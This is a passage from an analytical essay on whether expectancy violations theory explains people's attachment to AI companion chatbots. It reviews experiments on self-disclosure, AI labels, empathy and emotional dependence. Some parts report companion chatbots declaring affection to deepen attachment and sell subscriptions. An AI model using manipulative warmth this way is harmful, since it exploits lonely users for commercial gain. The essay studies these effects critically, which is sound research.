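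Kleinert and colleagues looked for the reason in the wording of the answers. They scored self-disclosure by using software to measure the share of words in each text about the self, emotions and social life. In deep talk, the model's answers averaged 38.0 and the human answers, which were of similar length, averaged 32.3. Participants whose partner scored higher felt closer to that partner (a correlation of 0.24). Participants also disclosed slightly more with the model's answers (34.8) than with the human ones (33.3). Kleinert and colleagues conclude that the model's greater self-disclosure led participants to disclose more and feel closer.

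They may be right, but their evidence for each step is thin. A word count doesn't distinguish a painful confession from "I love my friends". The comparison used only 12 sets of answers, six from people and six from the model, so any other distinctive quality of the model's writing, such as polish or cheerfulness, would also have correlated with closeness. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the model disclosed more because people hold back in case a stranger reacts badly or misuses what they say, and a model has no such worry. Another possible reason is that the people in the laboratory were aiming for only 90 seconds per answer. The last step also lacks support, because participants who disclosed more did not feel reliably closer to their partner (the correlation was only 0.12), although Kleinert and colleagues state in their discussion section that they did.

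A bigger problem with the headline result is that Kleinert and colleagues compared only the final closeness ratings. They also published how much closeness rose in each group, so subtracting that rise from the final rating shows roughly where each group began.

| Partner's label | Source of the answers | Questions | Closeness at the start | Rise | Closeness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People | Small talk | 3.20 | 1.13 | 4.33 |
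| Human | Model | Small talk | 2.83 | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| Human | People | Deep talk | 2.78 | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| Human | Model | Deep talk | 3.15 | 1.33 | 4.48 |
| AI | People | Deep talk | 2.67 | 1.03 | 3.70 |
| AI | Model | Deep talk | 2.72 | 1.02 | 3.74 |

(The paper gives the final ratings under the AI label only as averages across groups, so the last two rows are approximate.)

Of the two deep-talk groups with a supposedly human partner, the one about to read the model's deep-talk answers already felt closer by 0.37 points. This difference must be chance, because both groups had read the same introductory answers, all written by the model. It makes up more than half of the final gap of 0.63. The remaining 0.26 is the difference in how much closeness rose, and the published margins of error suggest that it is also small enough to be chance.

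Kleinert and colleagues say they ignored the starting ratings because participants had already formed impressions from the introductions and from any AI label. That makes sense for comparing labels, but not for comparing the model's answers with people's answers under the same label. So the claim that the model outperformed people is shaky, as is the claim that extra disclosure was responsible.

The more reliable finding is that closeness rose by about a point in every group. The rise didn't require deep questions or a responsive partner, since none of the partner's answers responded to anything the participant had written. The study had no group that only filled in the ratings twice, but *Digital connection real bonding* provides a better comparison for conversations between people. Participants who exchanged messages felt closer to their partner than participants who wrote alone felt to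 someone they knew was writing about the same topic. Whether the topic was abstract or concrete made no difference.

### The argument from the AI label

In the second study by Kleinert and colleagues, another 170 students did the deep-talk exchange with a partner they believed was an AI. Half read the model's answers and half read the human answers. The researchers compared them with the 164 deep-talk participants from the first study, who had read the same answers but believed they came from a person.

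Closeness still rose under the AI label, by 1.03 points, but it ended lower, at 3.72 compared with 4.17 under the human label. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The model's answers seem to have lost the most, falling from 4.48 to about 3.74, while the human answers fell from 3.85 to about 3.70. (Statistically, the label's effect did not differ reliably between the two.)

This is hard to reconcile with premise 3. People generally expect less intimacy from a machine than from another student. If so, a treasured memory should have exceeded expectations by more when participants believed it came from an AI, and according to the equation that separates surprise from warmth, it should have produced more closeness. The AI label should have increased closeness most for the model's answers, because they were the most personal.

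A rough check of the ratings suggests that surprise did not make up for an initial disadvantage from the AI label, even partly. The groups with an AI partner started about 0.27 points behind, which was more than half of the final gap. Surprise should have helped them catch up during the personal questions, but they fell a little further behind, gaining 1.03 points against 1.21. Given the margins of error, the AI label is unlikely to have given a net advantage of more than about 0.1 points during this stage.

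A defender of Burgoon's theory could reasonably reply that the label not only changes what participants expect but also lowers the partner's communicator reward valence. A fellow student might become a friend, and her good opinion is worth having, whereas an AI that answers eight questions and disappears offers neither benefit. Participants did seem less interested in the supposed AI. They wrote an average of 182 words to it, compared with 198 to the supposed human, and those who wrote less felt less close to their partner.

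Low reward valence could reduce closeness in two ways. People might like an unrewarding partner less, however it behaves. They might also interpret its ambiguous acts less kindly, as the theory holds. A childhood memory from an AI is ambiguous because a reader could take it as a friendly gesture or as something made up. If participants thought it was made up, the unexpected disclosure was a negative violation, and the theory predicts the drop in closeness that Kleinert and colleagues found.

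The reply is flawed because it makes almost any result compatible with the theory. As with Lew and Walther's shop chatbot, a larger loss from the label could hide a gain from surprise, but the final ratings would look the same if surprise added nothing. If closeness had gone up instead, a defender could have said that surprise outweighed the loss.

Kleinert and colleagues did not take the two measurements needed to separate the effect of surprise from the ordinary effect of disclosure. After the introductions and before the first personal question, participants would predict how much the partner will reveal. They would also rate how much they would enjoy getting to know the partner and how much its interest in them would matter. Researchers could then compare people who find the partner equally rewarding but predict different amounts of disclosure. Those who predict less should end up closer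 to the partner if surprise adds to closeness, but predictions should make no difference if disclosure works only by ordinary means.

The people giving these answers would still differ in other ways, and someone who thinks well of AI will probably also predict more openness from it. Giving everyone an AI partner and randomly assigning descriptions of it, as in the missing experiment on warmth, would avoid that problem. Participants would also need to say afterwards whether they liked how much the partner revealed, because an unwelcome surprise shouldn't count against premise 3.

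Asking participants for predictions would also show whether their expectations were low to begin with. Before the personal questions started, they had read the supposed AI's name, age, home town and university subject, so they may have expected it to answer everything as a student would. In that case their expectations weren't low, and the label result provides little evidence about surprise in either direction.

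Labeling a partner as AI doesn't always reduce connection. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn asked 801 people to share good news with a partner who responded either supportively or less supportively. Participants' feelings afterwards depended on how the partner responded, but not on whether they believed it was a chatbot or a human. Ho, Hancock and Miner found a similar result, and Raveendhran and Foulk's participants counted on support more when it was labeled as AI. In all three experiments only the participant confided, whereas Kleinert's partners confided too. People may accept a machine more readily as a listener than as someone with memories to share, but no experiment seems to have compared the two directly.

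### How the chatbot responds to the user

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) reports experiments on the chatbot as a listener. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes, on any topic, with one of three versions of a chatbot. One was instructed to be warm, empathetic and human-like, another kept to facts and avoided emotional language, and the third had its default style. People felt closer to the warm version than to either of the others, and rated it as more empathetic and human-like. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) adds that they also reported a greater sense of belonging. The default version did about as well as the factual one.

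The second experiment, with 158 people, dropped the default version and had the chatbot ask either small-talk questions or personal questions adapted from the Fast Friends Procedure. The warm style again produced more closeness. Deeper questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, those who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt closer to it. According to Dolan, personal details gave the chatbot more to be supportive about.

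On this account, the chatbot creates closeness by drawing the user out and then responding well, and it doesn't need to disclose anything itself. That would explain why the boiler message worked even on a reader who ignored the line about thinking of her all day, because the question about the operation responded to something she had disclosed.

Telari and colleagues assigned the questions and the style at random, so the evidence for both effects is strong. How those effects came about is less certain, because participants rated the chatbot's responsiveness and their closeness to it after the same conversation, and anyone who had enjoyed the chat would tend to rate both highly. Surprise also remains a possible explanation, because the experiment varied the chatbot's warmth but not what people expected.

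A chatbot's self-disclosure seems to help mainly as part of a good response. In *You Go First*, 86 people talked to what they thought was a chatbot, but a person was secretly producing its replies. When some of them disclosed things about themselves, it did the same, without tailoring what it said. They trusted it more but did not feel significantly more friendship towards it. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a chatbot. Their stress fell most when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something about itself, and less when it did only one of these.

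### A chatbot with the user's own worries

Oh and colleagues tested one way to tailor a chatbot's disclosures to the user. They recruited 210 people to talk to GPT-4o about their careers and analysed the conversations of 170. One group got a chatbot with no persona, and another got one that made brief, generic disclosures such as "I've felt that too". For the third group, the chatbot first asked about the user's main concern, then offered five invented characters who had been through something similar. For example, a user who worried about getting into AI research might talk to a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to find a research job.

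Generic disclosure was little better than none. The matched character raised rapport ratings, especially for how relevant the chatbot seemed and how much of a bond people felt with it. Users also showed a clear pattern of reciprocity with it. The table gives the share of their next messages that contained deep self-disclosure.

| Chatbot | After a deep disclosure by the chatbot | After any other message |
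|---|---|---|
| Generic disclosures | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Matched character | 62.0% | 24.9% |

When the chatbot made generic disclosures, users disclosed almost as much after its other messages as after those disclosures. With a matched character, users disclosed much more after the character had disclosed something, though partly because they disclosed so little after its other messages. The chatbot with no persona hardly ever disclosed anything deeply, so no comparison was possible. A conversation can also turn serious for both sides at once, so one disclosure may not have caused the other. Participants in the third group had also chosen their character from the five, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the ratings by itself.

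A matched character's circumstances resemble the user's. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a similar temperament. They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Every participant talked to two versions of a language model, knowing that both were AI, and then rated six statements about each version from −2 to +2, such as "I felt that we are similar" and "I would chat with them again". Castiello and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score for affiliation, which is close to social attraction.

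In the first experiment, one version of the chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. Participants generally preferred the calm version, which scored 0.61 against about −0.20 for the anxious one, but more anxious participants tended to like the anxious version more (a correlation of 0.30). In the second experiment, extroverts liked an extroverted version more than introverts did (a correlation of 0.28). Calm people had no special liking for the calm version, nor did introverts for the introverted one.

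In the third experiment, participants filled in a personality questionnaire, and the researchers used the scores to give one version of GPT-4.1 the participant's own personality and another the exact opposite. Participants liked the matching version better by 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and 64% of them preferred it. The preference was stronger when the two versions' personalities were further apart.

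Participants may have preferred the mirror chatbot partly, or even mainly, because it was friendlier rather than because it was similar to them. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a chatbot with the opposite personality is disagreeable. The mirror version wrote many more positive messages and fewer negative ones. A preference for friendly chatbots would also explain why agreeable participants preferred the mirror most strongly, since a disagreeable participant's mirror is disagreeable too. To separate similarity from warmth, the researchers would have to match a chatbot to the user on traits that don't affect how friendly it sounds. Participants had also been asked to judge whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which may have encouraged them to overlook that it wasn't.

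Similarity is unlikely to produce pleasant surprises, however much it contributes to the effect. In two of their three experiments, Castiello and colleagues found that participants' messages tended to match the mood of the chatbot's. They suggest that this matching may have made the conversations more predictable and so strengthened the sense of connection. This explanation is nearly the opposite of premise 3, but it is untested because they did not ask participants to predict anything.

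## What changes when the speaker has no shared history and no stake

Suppose the woman with the broken boiler spends ten days looking after her sister, then comes home to a message that reads "I missed you". It could come from an old friend, from a neighbour she has spoken to once, from a chatbot that stores notes on their past conversations, or from one that stores nothing. The words might please her in all four cases. But Burgoon developed her theory to explain how people react to each other, and the woman can learn things from a person's unexpected warmth that she can't learn from a chatbot's.

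### One sentence from four speakers

The table shows what she could reasonably infer in each case.

| Speaker | Regard for her | Cost to the speaker | Future conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old friend | Probably fond of her in particular | Little effort, but she will notice if the friend didn't mean it | Likely to call, visit and help |
| Neighbour she has met once | Could be attraction, loneliness or an ulterior motive | Risk of embarrassment and rejection | Will probably approach her again, otherwise hard to predict |
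| Chatbot with stored memories | No sign that it prefers her to other users | None that she can identify | Will reply whenever she writes, and may mention earlier conversations |
| Chatbot without memories | No sign of preference, and no record that she was away | None that she can identify | Will reply whenever she writes, as if they had just met |

The friend's message is credible because the woman can compare it with years of birthdays, favours and quarrels, and because the friend knows she will wonder why if no visit follows. Effort doesn't explain its credibility, since it takes only a few seconds to type. The neighbour takes a bigger risk, because he and the woman will keep meeting on the stairs. His message is probably the most surprising of the four, but also hard to interpret.

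The chatbot with stored memories has some factual basis for saying "I missed you", because its records show a ten-day gap. The other chatbot has no record of ever talking to her. Unless the app supplies the date of her last visit, its "I missed you" resembles a "welcome back" from a shop assistant who says it to everyone.

How much the sentence reveals about special regard depends on a ratio:

P(message | special regard) / P(message | no special regard).

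Suppose the friend would write "I missed you" after 60% of absences if she were especially fond of the woman, and after 10% out of politeness if she weren't. The message is then six times as likely if the friend is especially fond of her. If the woman had thought the chances of special fondness were even, she should now put them at six to one, or about 86%. Now suppose a companion app sends the same message to 90% of users who return after a week, whoever they are. The message is equally likely however the chatbot regards her, so she has learned nothing about its regard for her.

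This result holds whether or not a chatbot can feel anything, because a message that nearly every returning user receives doesn't show that the chatbot feels differently about her than about the others.

The question about her sister's operation was personalised, since no other user received it, but that doesn't make it selective. Another user of the same app probably gets an equally attentive question about his knee.

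### The argument from history

One argument against applying Burgoon's theory to chatbots concerns the lack of a shared past. It has five steps.

1. People interpret someone's unexpected behaviour partly by comparing it with how that person has treated them before.
2. A new chatbot has not treated the user in any way before.
3. She therefore can't interpret its warmth as a change in how it regards her.
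4. Unexpected warmth from a person is attractive partly because it seems to show such a change.
5. The warmth of a new chatbot should therefore be less attractive than the same warmth from someone she knows.

The argument is about what a surprise means to the user, and it doesn't rule out a new chatbot surprising her. Strangers surprise people too, and the relationship is only one of Griffin's three sources of expectations. A user can also base expectations on the setting and the kind of product.

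The best-known evidence for step 4 is a 1965 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder. It tested whether people prefer someone who grows to like them over someone who has liked them from the beginning, which Finkel and Baumeister (2010), in *Attraction and Rejection*, list among the classic questions in attraction research. Students had several short meetings with another student and overheard what she thought of them after each one. They liked her more when her opinion had risen from unfavourable to favourable than when it had been favourable throughout.

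This looks like Burgoon's prediction, because the final praise surprised only the students who had heard criticism first. But they also had reason to find it more credible, since someone who changes her mind seems to have based her new opinion on evidence, whereas someone who praises them from the start may praise everyone. If surprise explains the result, a chatbot that starts out brisk and becomes affectionate should benefit in the same way. If the students responded because they believed the speaker had come to know them and think better of them, only users who believe this of the chatbot should respond.

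A chatbot often grows warmer because of the user's own behaviour. Language models tend to match the tone of what people write to them, so a user who adds endearments will usually get some back. *Overattribution of Liking in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Kashian and colleagues, 2016) found that people talking online mistook the results of their own influence for their partner's affection. The member of MyBoyfriendIsAI who began with cute emoji and terms of endearment may have made the same mistake.

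A chatbot does not stay new for long, however, and many products now store past conversations. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 Chinese-speaking adults in close relationships with chatbots, who had used them for six months on average. One had given his Character.AI friend an injured leg, and the character later forgot the injury. "It pulls me right out of the moment," he said. A woman had created a shy male friend on the Chinese app Xingye, and his tone gradually became flirtatious although she had not changed his personality. She felt she had lost a real relationship.

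Both users compared the character's behaviour with how it had behaved before. The woman's case is especially relevant because her friend became more affectionate, and she disliked the change as out of character for him. So premise 2 of the argument stops being true after a few weeks or months of use.

A chatbot's record of past chats doesn't have to be complete for users to grow closer to it. In *Beyond human bonds*, Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users, who acknowledged its memory problems but grew closer to it anyway. One randomised trial also found no clear effect of giving a model memory of earlier chats. The user's own memory may be enough, since her expectations depend on what she remembers rather than on what the chatbot has stored.

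A record of past chats differs from a history with a friend. A user's friend may once have driven across the county at midnight to help her, or given up a holiday, and she can remember this when the friend writes "I missed you". A chatbot may have sent her a thousand kind replies, but she has no reason to think that any of them was harder to give than the others.

### The argument from stake

The other argument concerns what the speaker risks or gives up.

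1. A person's unexpected warmth is informative because people are selective about whom they are warm to, because warmth takes effort, and because the recipient may reject it.
2. A chatbot is warm to anyone who opens the app, gives up nothing to write a kind message, and loses nothing if the user is cold in return.
3. Its warmth is therefore not evidence of special regard.
4. Warmth from a person attracts people partly because they infer special regard from it.
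5. Unexpected warmth should therefore attract people less when it comes from a chatbot.

There is good evidence that people care about selectivity. In *Effects of Personalistic Self-Disclosure* (1981), Taylor, Gould and Brounstein influenced how participants explained another person's intimate disclosures. Participants liked the person more when they thought that something about themselves, rather than the person's general openness, had prompted the disclosures.

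In *Selective vs. Unselective Romantic Desire* (2006), Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues studied speed dating. As The Psychologist describes it, 150 students had four-minute dates with between 9 and 13 people of the opposite sex. After each date they rated how desirable the other person was and how likely that person was to find the other daters desirable. Students tended to be attracted to people who were attracted to them in particular, but less attracted to people who desired nearly everyone. The researchers concluded that "the need to feel special" matters even in the first few moments of a romantic encounter. A companion chatbot that offers love to every customer is even less selective than a speed dater who desires nearly everyone.

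Communicating by text can make people feel more singled out. In *The disclosure-intimacy link in computer-mediated communication*, Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2011) randomly assigned people to talk, face to face or by text, with someone who secretly worked for the experimenters. This person made either very intimate or less intimate disclosures. Intimate disclosures increased feelings of intimacy more in text than face to face. Participants who communicated by text were also more likely to attribute the disclosures to their relationship with this person, and this tendency statistically accounted for the whole difference.

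A later experiment, *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication* (2017), supports Jiang and colleagues' account. Receivers' explanations for the other person's disclosure linked it to liking, but did not lead receivers to disclose more in return. Text chat therefore encourages chatbot users to think a disclosure is about them. This was a reasonable guess for Jiang and colleagues' participants, because a person who confides in someone may well have chosen them. A chatbot's confession gives users much less reason to think so.

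### Empathy under a human or an AI label

Step 4 implies that kind words should be worth less to someone who thinks a machine wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. Those participants rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Their ratings were lower if they suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human had used AI.

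The penalty for the AI label depended on what the reply expressed. Psychologists often divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person's welfare. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that each emphasised one of the three. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same whether they were labelled as AI or human. They rated replies that emphasised sharing or caring as more empathic when they thought a human had written them.

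This suggests that the two remarks that pleased the woman with the boiler may have worked differently. The question about her sister's operation mainly showed understanding, so it should lose little of its effect when it comes from a chatbot. "I've been thinking about you all day" expresses care, as "I missed you" does, so it should lose more.

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a class project at Stanford, repeated one of the studies with a newer model and 272 people. The gap between the human and AI labels was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, and was again clearer for sharing and caring than for understanding. But participants who believed that an AI had written the reply still rated its empathy at more than 8 out of 10 on average (the write-up gives both 8.03 and 8.46). People may value a machine's kindness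 less than a human's and still like it a great deal.

People also seem to value having a human read about their experience, even without a reply. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier account of five of the studies, reports that some participants would wait up to two years for a human to reply, or just to read about their experience, rather than get an immediate reply from an AI. The two-year figure probably expresses a principle rather than an actual plan to wait. Still, better wording can't explain a preference for a human who reads but doesn't reply.

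Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found much less evidence of a penalty. They ran two experiments, with 641 and 500 people, on advice for someone facing a break-up. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half, and the researchers varied the labels independently of the true source. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale from the first experiment. (A third group saw no label.)

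| What participants rated | GPT-4 text, human label | GPT-4 text, AI label | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.13 | 3.91 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Understanding | 4.18 | 3.98 | 3.58 | 3.54 |
| Sharing feelings | 3.34 | 3.23 | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Caring | 4.32 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 3.86 |

Participants preferred GPT-4's texts on every measure except sharing feelings, where the true source made no reliable difference. The label had no statistically significant effect on any of the four ratings, but all eight comparisons in the table favour the human label, by 0.04 to 0.22 points, so a small penalty for the AI label is quite possible.

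The two teams' results may be compatible, because Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice to somebody else. If an AI label mainly removes the sense that someone cares about the reader, it should matter less when the message isn't addressed to the reader. The researchers also selected the GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had found most human, and excluded 288 of 931 participants for misremembering their instructions. Either choice could have affected the size of the penalty.

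An AI label lowered closeness in Kleinert's exchange of personal answers, but not in every experiment. According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but they rate a text as less empathic if they believe an AI produced it. The four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that a higher rating doesn't always determine whom people choose. The AI label therefore seems to reduce the appeal of warmth in some situations, as the argument from stake predicts, but it rarely removes that appeal.

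### Attraction without special regard

The appeal remains partly because people can respond to kind words without believing that the words reveal anything. A participant in Zhang and Xie's study knew that her chatbot's tender messages were "just the algorithm at work", but they sometimes moved her to tears. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, propose that people react automatically to human-like cues while knowing that they are dealing with a machine. They compare this to virtual reality, which can feel real to someone who knows that it isn't. If they are right, step 3 of the argument from stake can be true while step 5 is false, because the attraction doesn't have to depend on an inference.

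Some users do think about the inference, however. Another participant doubted that ChatGPT could be selective. She asked it why it was "so determined to say that you chose me" when it had to execute its code.

A third user was hurt when, during a role-played date, her AI partner chatted happily with another character of the opposite sex. She thought a romantic partner should be loyal. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, users expected to mourn when they imagined that their companion was in love with hundreds of other people. Users like these value affection partly because it is exclusive, even when it comes from software.

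A chatbot can also offer real rewards that don't depend on regard. Rupprechter et al. point out that a colleague may not answer a text, but a chatbot always replies. Burgoon's concept of reward valence includes the power to reward later, and a dependable reply at three in the morning is such a reward. The woman can therefore learn something useful about the chatbot's future conduct from its message, even if she learns nothing about its feelings. But she learns little that she couldn't already predict, because the chatbot will reply whether or not it has said that it missed her.

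The lack of risk may itself be attractive. Petrova (2025), in *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI*, describes a study by Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick in which Replika users felt safer telling secrets to their chatbots than to people. They had told the chatbots about past trauma, suicidal thoughts and sexual fantasies. One man valued Replika because it "lacks the biases and prejudices of humans". The Replika users Nikolajczyk and colleagues interviewed gained emotional support without expecting to give anything in return.

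A neighbour's affection means more because he risks rejection by expressing it. A user may also enjoy a chatbot's affection because the chatbot can't reject her. Some people may prefer affection that is easy to get, even if it tells them less about themselves, and loneliness or a fear of rejection could strengthen that preference.

The argument also leaves out the company behind the chatbot, which does have a stake. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* notes that Replika's users have to pay to set the relationship to "romantic partner". One of Zhang and Xie's participants had exchanged only a few sentences with an AI girlfriend app when it told him it was very attracted to him and wanted to take the next step. He thought the message was obviously meant to deepen his attachment quickly and sell him a subscription.

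He did infer something from the unexpected warmth, but it was about the company's motives. A commercial stake doesn't make the warmth selective either, since the company wants every user to subscribe. It does give the company a reason to keep the chatbot pleasant and available, but that reason can disappear when the business strategy changes, as Replika's users found out in February 2023.

### Who the violator is

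In Burgoon's theory, a violation draws attention to the person responsible for it, who in a conversation between two people is normally the speaker. When a companion chatbot turns cold after an update, however, the user has to decide whether to blame the character, the model or the company.

Djufril and colleagues surveyed 29 Replika users about the period when the app stopped engaging in erotic role-play. The participants, aged 16 to 72, came from online Replika communities and considered themselves in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Nearly all had felt intense distress. A 62-year-old man compared the change to hearing someone he loved say "let's just be friends", and said he had cried.

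According to the theory, such a bad violation should have made the chatbot less attractive. But many participants were angry with the developers and saw the chatbot as a fellow victim with no control over its behaviour. This seemed to strengthen the bond. One participant recalled how their Replika had helped them and felt it was now their turn to support the chatbot.

People excuse each other in a similar way. If a friend stops calling because her employer has sent her somewhere without a telephone, nobody thinks less of her. But the friend's earlier affection was her own, whereas Replika's developers had shaped both the affectionate version of the chatbot and the cold one. Blaming the company for the rejection while giving the chatbot all the credit for the love is therefore inconsistent, though understandable, because it lets people keep a relationship that matters to them.

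If many users assign credit and blame this way, unpleasant surprises will do less harm to their attachment than Burgoon's theory predicts. Kindness would make the companion more attractive to them, while coldness would mainly lower their opinion of the company. The survey can't show how common this is because it was small, most participants were men, and people who blamed the chatbot itself had probably left the online communities where the researchers recruited.

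Zhang and Xie's interviews suggest other ways to assign responsibility. The woman whose AI partner enjoyed someone else's company asked it why and concluded that her own prompt settings were to blame. Another participant attributed her companion's erratic behaviour to "technological limitations" and decided to be patient. The man with the AI girlfriend app, by contrast, held the company responsible for the app's declaration of attraction.

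A shared history may explain part of the difference. The man had exchanged only a few sentences with his AI girlfriend, so he had no relationship to protect and a commercial motive came easily to mind. The committed Replika users had long seen their companions as individuals separate from the company. If so, a declaration of love in the first conversation is more likely to seem like a sales tactic than the same declaration after three months. New companions would then be at a disadvantage when their warmth is most likely to surprise users.

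### Which parts of the theory still apply

Burgoon's concept of expectancy applies to chatbots with little change. It requires only that users predict how the chatbot will behave, which they can do without believing that it has intentions or feelings. Violation valence also applies, because users can find "I missed you" sweet, false or creepy without deciding what kind of thing said it.

Communicator reward valence needs a new definition, because it combines three things that usually go together in a person but not in a chatbot. The first is what the chatbot reliably provides, such as patience and quick answers. The second is how much the user values its approval, which may be very little if the user thinks it would approve of anyone. The third is what the company can give or take away, including the chatbot's memory and personality. A committed Replika user in February 2023 might have rated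 the companion highly and the company very low. A single rating of how rewarding Replika was would miss this difference.

When a chatbot treats all its users alike, its unexpected warmth toward one of them isn't a sign of special regard. Some users may still take it as one, and researchers could find out how much this matters by adapting Taylor, Gould and Brounstein's experiment. Every participant would have the same chatbot and receive the same "I missed you" after a few days away. Half would learn that the app sends this message to everyone who returns. If that half liked the chatbot less, a belief in special regard must have been part of its appeal, and honest labelling could reduce that part. If both halves liked it equally, telling users that a chatbot's affection isn't personal would probably do little to reduce their attachment.

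## From liking to emotional dependence

Suppose the woman with the broken boiler still talks to her chatbot every evening a year later. She may simply enjoy it, but she may also lie awake when the app is down or have stopped ringing her sister. According to Premise 4, an attraction that began with a pleasant surprise can lead to this kind of dependence.

Burgoon's theory doesn't cover dependence, and someone can think very highly of a chatbot without needing it. Premise 4 therefore requires a further mechanism that turns a good opinion into dependence.

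### Attraction, attachment, heavy use and dependence

People often use these terms interchangeably, but researchers measure them in different ways.

| Concept | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Wanting the chatbot as a friend or a partner for tasks | Ratings of how likeable it is, or whether it could be a friend |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with this particular chatbot | Ratings of sadness when conversations end, or of how irreplaceable it is |
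| Heavy use | Many messages or many hours | App records, or users' own estimates |
| Emotional dependence | A continued need for the chatbot to manage feelings, with distress at its loss or neglect of other things for it | Questions about urges, preoccupation and distress; signs in transcripts |

Hours of use alone don't show whether someone is emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A student who practises Spanish with one for three hours a day is a heavy user but may feel nothing for it. A widower who talks to one for ten minutes at bedtime, and can't sleep otherwise, is dependent on it, though his app records would look unremarkable. Attachment isn't a problem in itself, since people are also attached to their friends and dogs.

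Many survey questions about dependence come from addiction research. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts a Facebook addiction scale to ask companion users about salience (the chatbot dominates their thoughts), tolerance (they need more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (they feel bad without it). The sample question for withdrawal is whether users could see themselves becoming restless or troubled if someone prohibited them from using their companion. Anyone fond of a companion might say yes, so the question may measure attachment as well as dependence.

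*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales poorly matched young adults' own accounts of their dependence on AI, particularly where the scales relied on time spent. One item used to measure problematic use is whether people become fully absorbed when using a chatbot, but many people would say the same about reading a good novel.

"Addiction" may also be the wrong word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that the bonds are meaningful to the people who have them, but don't think the studies show attachment in the strict psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. It is safer to treat dependence on chatbots as a matter of degree than as a diagnosis.

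### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, as when someone enjoys a restaurant and wants to go back. But one can occur without the other, as when a gambler keeps playing a slot machine that stopped being fun months ago.

Attraction in Burgoon's sense is mostly liking. It becomes dependence only if wanting increases, or at least persists, when the pleasure fades.

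Surprise could plausibly start this process. In standard accounts of reward learning, an outcome that is better than expected raises the value a person attaches to whatever came before it. If the woman opens the app and finds unexpected kindness, she learns to associate the two. Because of this, she can keep returning after the kindness has stopped surprising her.

The simplest version of this account uses the same arithmetic as the earlier model of fading surprise. Wanting should grow fastest in the first few sessions and then level off, because each increase depends on how much surprise is left. It should increase more for a user who expected little than for one who expected a lot, but both should end up wanting the chatbot about equally, since both eventually learn how warm it really is.

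### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

The best evidence on how liking and wanting develop comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave people chatbots that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour, which in this trial also included humour, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure.

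They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activity of a language model (Meta's Llama 3.1) while it wrote. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

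A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override the instruction by asking the chatbot to "act more like a tool". In simulated attempts to do this, models that relied on written instructions changed their behaviour by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model barely changed. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering strength increased, with little loss of coherence.

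In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race, signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths, a topic (personal and emotional matters, or debates about UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 90% stayed to the end. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each.

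Most of the results compare the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, month's average | What happened during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm chatbots' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for all chatbots, faster for warmer ones |
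| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for all chatbots, faster for warmer ones |

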